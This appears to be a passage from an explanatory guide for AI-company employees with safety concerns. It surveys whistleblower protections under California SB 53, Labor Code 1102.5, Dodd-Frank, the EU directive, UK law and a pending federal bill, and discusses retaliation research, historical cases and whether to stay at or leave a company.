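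Employees who sue for retaliation need to show only that their report probably contributed to the company's action against them. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway. A court can also order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the dismissal would frighten other covered employees.

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, which is why the burden of proof matters. But a child-safety concern would rarely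 meet SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk, so this part of the law might not cover even a strong retaliation claim.

SB 53 also makes some of a company's own promises legally binding. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. If the company's framework promised an exercise with biologists and the company skipped it, the engineer would be reporting a breach of the law. But the penalty is small compared with the $10 million that a 13-day launch delay would have cost in the earlier example, so a company that thought only about money would rather pay the fine.

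Employees whom SB 53 doesn't cover can still use an older California law, Labor Code section 1102.5. As Bullock and Arnold (2025) told the state's AI working group in *Whistleblower Protections Comments*, it protects people who report violations of any state, federal or local law, whether to the government or inside their company. Sam could use it to report that his employer had broken its published framework. If he thought only that a model was too dangerous to release, and releasing it was legal, neither law would clearly protect him.

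Nobody outside the state government knows how many employees have used SB 53. The Attorney General has to publish anonymised figures every year, starting in 2027.

### Federal and foreign law

One important American law, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, doesn't protect whistleblowers who report only to their employer, though many people in technology have heard this said of American law in general. The US Supreme Court settled the question about this financial law in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018). Paul Somers, a vice-president, said his company had dismissed him for telling senior managers about suspected securities violations. The court ruled that the act didn't protect him from retaliation because he hadn't told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets.

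Because of the ruling, an AI employee who thinks the company has misled investors about safety and wants Dodd-Frank's protection should speak to a lawyer about going to the SEC before, or as well as, telling a manager. The ruling doesn't affect other laws, including SB 53 and section 1102.5, which both protect internal reports. An engineer who believes that a lawful launch is reckless has no protection under Dodd-Frank, wherever they report it.

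AIWI also cites research finding that people who reported internally made up over 90 per cent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws, and says that reporting internally may increase the risk of retaliation. The figure can't show that, because most people report internally first. If 950 employees report internally and 90 suffer retaliation, while 50 report externally and 10 suffer it, internal reporters account for 90 per cent of the cases. Yet only about 9 per cent of them suffer retaliation, compared with 20 per cent of external reporters.

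A federal bill would close much of the gap. Six senators from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on 15 May 2025, and it went to the Senate's health, education, labour and pensions committee. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), the protection would cover reports of security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, and a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger to public safety. An employee could therefore report a serious danger without identifying a rule the company had broken.

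The bill was still pending in November 2026. Senator Chuck Grassley had tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Congress could also weaken California's existing protections. In September, Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) described a draft bill that would let the Commerce Secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. It would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks, though it is unclear whether that would affect SB 53's whistleblower sections. President Trump suggested that he wouldn't sign new rules for AI.

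The European Union's 2019 Whistleblowing Directive protects employees, contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former workers who report breaches of EU law. Koivula and Koch explain that these people can report inside the organisation, to a national authority or, in some urgent or risky situations, to the public. Since 2 August 2026 the directive has explicitly covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Before then, people who reported some AI matters were already protected under rules on subjects such as product safety and privacy, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*.

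The European Commission's AI Office has an encrypted reporting tool for people who work with AI providers. The office promises to confirm receipt within 7 working days and to say within 14 whether it can handle the case. It should then explain what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. It can reply to people who stay anonymous. An engineer in San Francisco could report concerns about a model sold in Europe, but would probably struggle to use a European directive to get a job back in California.

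### When nobody has broken a rule

Bommasani and colleagues found that most whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, and suggested that policymakers consider wider protection for AI. Bullock and Arnold list American precedents that protect workers even if no rule was broken. These laws cover civil servants who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, and railway workers who report a hazardous condition in good faith.

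They also warned against protecting reports of danger only when the company has broken its own policy, because companies would then have a reason to write weaker policies. SB 53 avoids this by protecting reports of serious danger even when the company has not broken its own policy. But its penalty for breaching a framework still gives a company some reason to keep the framework vague.

The table applies each law to an employee who accepts that a launch is lawful but thinks it too dangerous.

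| Law | Does it protect the report? |
|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes, if a covered employee has reasonable cause to believe there is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk |
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | No, because the employee must suspect a violation |
| Dodd-Frank Act | No |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Probably, but it isn't law |
| EU Whistleblowing Directive | Only if the launch may breach EU law |
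| UK Employment Rights Act 1996 | Yes, if the worker reasonably believes that someone's health or safety is in danger and that the report is in the public interest |

British whistleblowing law matters because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. It protects employees most readily when they report to their employer, and sets stricter conditions for telling a journalist. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, so an employee could argue that a severely shortened evaluation breaches the Act.

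Under SB 53, the engineer's position depends on the words "specific and substantial". A bioweapons risk is clearly the kind of danger the law covers, and the engineer can point to three serious problems that only the biologists found last time. But the engineer told the executive, "I don't know whether this model has similar problems." A company lawyer would say that this describes missing evidence rather than a danger. No court seems to have decided how much an employee needs to know.

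Someone who objects to the whole AI race, as Coxon did, is in a weaker position. He didn't accuse Anthropic of breaking a rule, so a prosecutor would have nothing to investigate. His complaint was political, so it made sense for him to take it to the public.

### Where to get advice

An employee should talk to an independent lawyer before contacting a regulator or journalist, and preferably before making a high-stakes report inside the company. The company's lawyers have to protect the company. An outside lawyer can check the employment contract, equity terms and any exit agreement, and work out which laws apply. Federal trade secrets law also lets an employee show a lawyer confidential material in order to report a suspected violation of law, though that helps less when nobody has broken the law.

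Several organisations can help someone find a lawyer:

- AIWI's Contact Hub lists specialist non-profits and lawyers who work for free. AIWI also runs a grant scheme for whistleblowers' legal costs.
- The Signals Network and Psst.org support people who report problems in technology companies.
- The National Whistleblower Center and the Government Accountability Project work on American cases in many industries.
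- Protect runs a free advice line for workers in Britain.

Outside advisers have their own views and incentives. The National Whistleblower Center generally advises people to avoid internal channels, which would be poor advice for an engineer whose executive might fix the problem quickly. Some American lawyers are paid a share of any whistleblower reward, but rewards come from fines, and a lawful launch doesn't lead to one. An employee who thinks a lawful launch is unsafe may therefore depend more on non-profits.

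An employee may also be unsure about a technical question. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. For example, an engineer might ask how often short tests miss problems that longer ones find, without naming the company or the model.

### Thirty famous whistleblowers

The best recent attempt to measure what happens to whistleblowers is *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026). It covers 30 people chosen at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by the Government Accountability Project and Wikipedia. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy. Beri and Baker spent between 90 minutes and three hours on each case, reading interviews, news reports and academic work, and filled in 58 fields about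 the person, the organisation and the outcome.

At least 26 of the 30 people Beri and Baker studied (87 per cent) seemed to have a moral motive. At least a third also seemed to hold a grudge, and about a quarter had a financial reason, so mixed motives are normal. The researchers compared several accounts of each case to try to look past what people said about themselves. A company that discovers that an employee holds a grudge still has to check the claim.

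Between 57 and 67 per cent suffered retaliation. The low figure assumes that none of the cases with missing information involved retaliation, and the high figure assumes that all of them did. Harassment was the most common form, followed by unfair dismissal, and at least four people received death threats. Reporting harmed the careers of 43 to 57 per cent, made little or no difference to 23 to 40 per cent, and helped 17 to 30 per cent.

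Half of the 30 famous whistleblowers first reported the problem inside the organisation and half outside, but at least 83 per cent made their last report to an outsider. The sample leaves out employees who got a problem fixed quickly and quietly, so it can't show that internal reports fail. A British study of callers to a whistleblowing advice line found the same shift towards outside reporting, but it has a similar bias, because people who have already solved their problem don't often call for advice.

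Beri and Baker acknowledge that their study also can't measure success rates, because they included only people who succeeded. If 30 people succeeded, the list of successes would look the same whether 60 or 3,000 people had gone public about serious dangers, although the success rate would be 50 per cent in the first case and 1 per cent in the second.

The retaliation figure could be too high, because dismissals make better news stories, or too low, because the list leaves out people whose employers silenced them early. It is best read as a warning that even successful whistleblowers often face retaliation. Only 4 of the 30 sought anonymity, and 2 of those later lost it, but a list of famous whistleblowers is likely to miss people who stayed anonymous.

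### Cases from AI and technology

AIWI looked at more than 70 AI safety cases and published 22, 6 involving named whistleblowers and 16 involving anonymous ones. All 6 named people tried internal channels before going outside, and AIWI reports that some change at the company followed in every case. But the sample is tiny, AIWI chose the cases, and it didn't ask the companies for their side. As with the 30 famous whistleblowers, these results are weak evidence of what would happen to the next person.

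It is also hard to tell how much difference each person made. AIWI says that Frances Haugen, who disclosed internal Facebook documents in 2021, directly shaped the EU's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act. Drafts of both laws were public before her disclosures, so she may have strengthened them but didn't start them. AIWI says in one place that Kokotajlo's case influenced California's SB 53, and in another that the direct link is unknown.

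The personal outcomes are easier to check. Three of the six people founded organisations that now work on holding AI companies to account, and one still works for the company they complained about. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won two legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation, but was still unemployed when AIWI wrote.

The 16 anonymous cases reached the public through journalists between March 2025 and February 2026. Six concerned OpenAI and five xAI. Some had visible effects. For example, after a report that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies and a Senate investigation began.

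Anonymity protects people less than it used to. According to a report based on a leak, OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages, email and documents, and used it to look for leakers by comparing news stories with what each employee could have seen.

### Project Dragonfly

Jack Poulson's resignation from Google is a useful case because the company abandoned the project he objected to. In August 2018 The Intercept revealed that Google was building a censored search engine for China, code-named Dragonfly. The app would have blocked searches about subjects such as human rights and peaceful protest. Most Google employees learned of the project from the press.

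Poulson was a research scientist at Google and didn't work on Dragonfly. He spent about a month asking managers to clarify what the company would and wouldn't do, according to AIWI. He didn't get an answer that satisfied him, and left at the end of August. In September he explained his reasons publicly and wrote to a Senate committee that was about to question a Google executive. His letter described a prototype that would have let a Chinese partner company look up a person's searches by phone number.

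Many others also opposed Dragonfly. About 1,400 employees signed a letter demanding more openness about such projects, human rights groups campaigned against it, and in October Vice-President Mike Pence called on Google to end it. In December The Intercept reported that Google's privacy staff had objected to how the team was using search data from a Chinese website Google owned. The team lost access to the data, which it needed to build the product, and Google moved engineers to other work. The following July, a Google executive told the Senate that the company had terminated the project.

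Four of the six choices in the table therefore played a visible part. An anonymous source told a journalist, Poulson left publicly and went to legislators, and others stayed. The privacy staff may have damaged the project most immediately, because they still worked at Google and could object to the use of data it depended on. But without the leak, they might not have known enough to object. Poulson gave senators precise information under his own name, which neither the leaker nor the privacy staff could safely do. Nobody can say how much he contributed to the result.

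Dragonfly was also easier to give up than most things a frontier developer does, because Google had a profitable search business without it. A company whose business is training frontier models can't give them up as easily.

### Whether to stay or leave

People who stay keep their access, so they can notice that the next test plan also drops the biologists' exercise and object before the launch. An outsider hears about it afterwards, if at all. A former employee's knowledge also goes out of date quickly when companies release new models every few months.

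Access is useful only if the employee uses it. An employee who says they are staying for influence should be able to name a decision they changed in the past year. If they can't, they may still have influence later, but they are relying on a prediction that is convenient for them to believe.

Employees thinking of leaving are usually told that someone less worried will take the job. This argument rests partly on arithmetic. If a pretraining researcher on a team of 100 resigns, the company takes three months to replace them, and the new person is 90 per cent as productive, the team loses about a third of one per cent of its work over the first year. Leaving to slow the company down would therefore be nearly pointless.

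But by the same reasoning, staying also achieves almost nothing unless the researcher would do something that a replacement wouldn't. A safety researcher often would, for instance by insisting on an extra exercise that a more relaxed successor would skip. So although people who test models and people who train them both find the replacement argument comforting, it is much stronger for those who test them.

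Some people think this calculation leaves out something important. The philosopher Bernard Williams (1973) imagined George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons and is offered a job developing them. If George refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research with more zeal. If only consequences matter, it seems George should accept. Williams thought that each of us is specially responsible for what we ourselves do, and that George could rightly refuse work that went against his deepest commitments.

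George's case is a good comparison for a worried pretraining researcher, since both would spend their days building the thing they fear. It fits the engineer badly, whose job is to find out whether the model is dangerous. An engineer who believes the short test was inadequate would be in George's position if they signed a statement calling it adequate, but not if they refused to sign and kept testing. Some employees can therefore deal with complicity by changing what they do at the company, without resigning.

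Leaving can also make a person more believable. Coxon had given up his Anthropic shares, so he could tell Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from the company's valuation. His resignation post had more than 115 million views by then. Giving up money shows that a person is sincere, but they may still be mistaken.

People who stay can be believable for other reasons. When Hubinger says that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, he is criticising the company that pays him, and he knows what it is currently doing.

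### What changed after people left

Companies have made changes after resignations, but the changes have seldom addressed the employee's reason for leaving. After Leike and Sutskever resigned in May 2024, OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team they had led. Eleven days after Leike publicly criticised the company, it announced a new board safety committee. Leike had complained about priorities and computing power, so a committee that included Altman was at best an indirect answer. Leaders of a safety team have reason to be cautious about resigning, because the team may not survive their departure.

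Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit agreement had a clearer effect, since the company dropped the terms after the press published them. OpenAI could make that change easily and within days. His larger complaint, that nobody was prepared for AGI, led to no similar change.

In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, left after a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models. She said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. According to AIWI, about 7,000 people signed a letter supporting her, members of Congress made inquiries, and Google reorganised its work on responsible AI. Google dismissed the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, a few months later, and language models went on to become central to its business.

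More happened after Coxon resigned, and it happened faster. Reuters reported that within a week, the leaders of some of the largest AI companies had called for a slower pace, AI shares had fallen worldwide, and senators were discussing new duties for developers. That month, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. But Pachocki had called for slowdowns two days before Coxon resigned, more than 1,300 employees had signed the July letter, and the attack on Hugging Face had already alarmed both companies. Coxon probably sped up or enlarged changes that others had prepared.

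Employees who leave can also change the industry by founding a new company. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic the next year. Supporters credit them with better safety research and with frameworks that rivals copied. Critics say they added another competitor to the AI race. Nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without Anthropic, so the disagreement can't be tested directly.

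This record contains no evidence that resigning would get the biologists' exercise restored. A report to the Attorney General might get it restored if the company promised the exercise in its framework. If the company made no such promise, the engineer probably has a better chance of changing the next test plan from inside than of reversing this launch from outside, provided the company hasn't begun to punish them for asking.

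It is easy to put off leaving indefinitely, because there is always another launch to influence. The engineer can guard against this by writing down, in March, what would change their mind, and giving a copy to a friend who will ask about it. The note should contain nothing confidential. It could say, "If the next big safety test gets cut and nobody will say why, I'll see a lawyer about reporting it. If by 1 September I can't name one decision I've improved, I'll start looking for another job."
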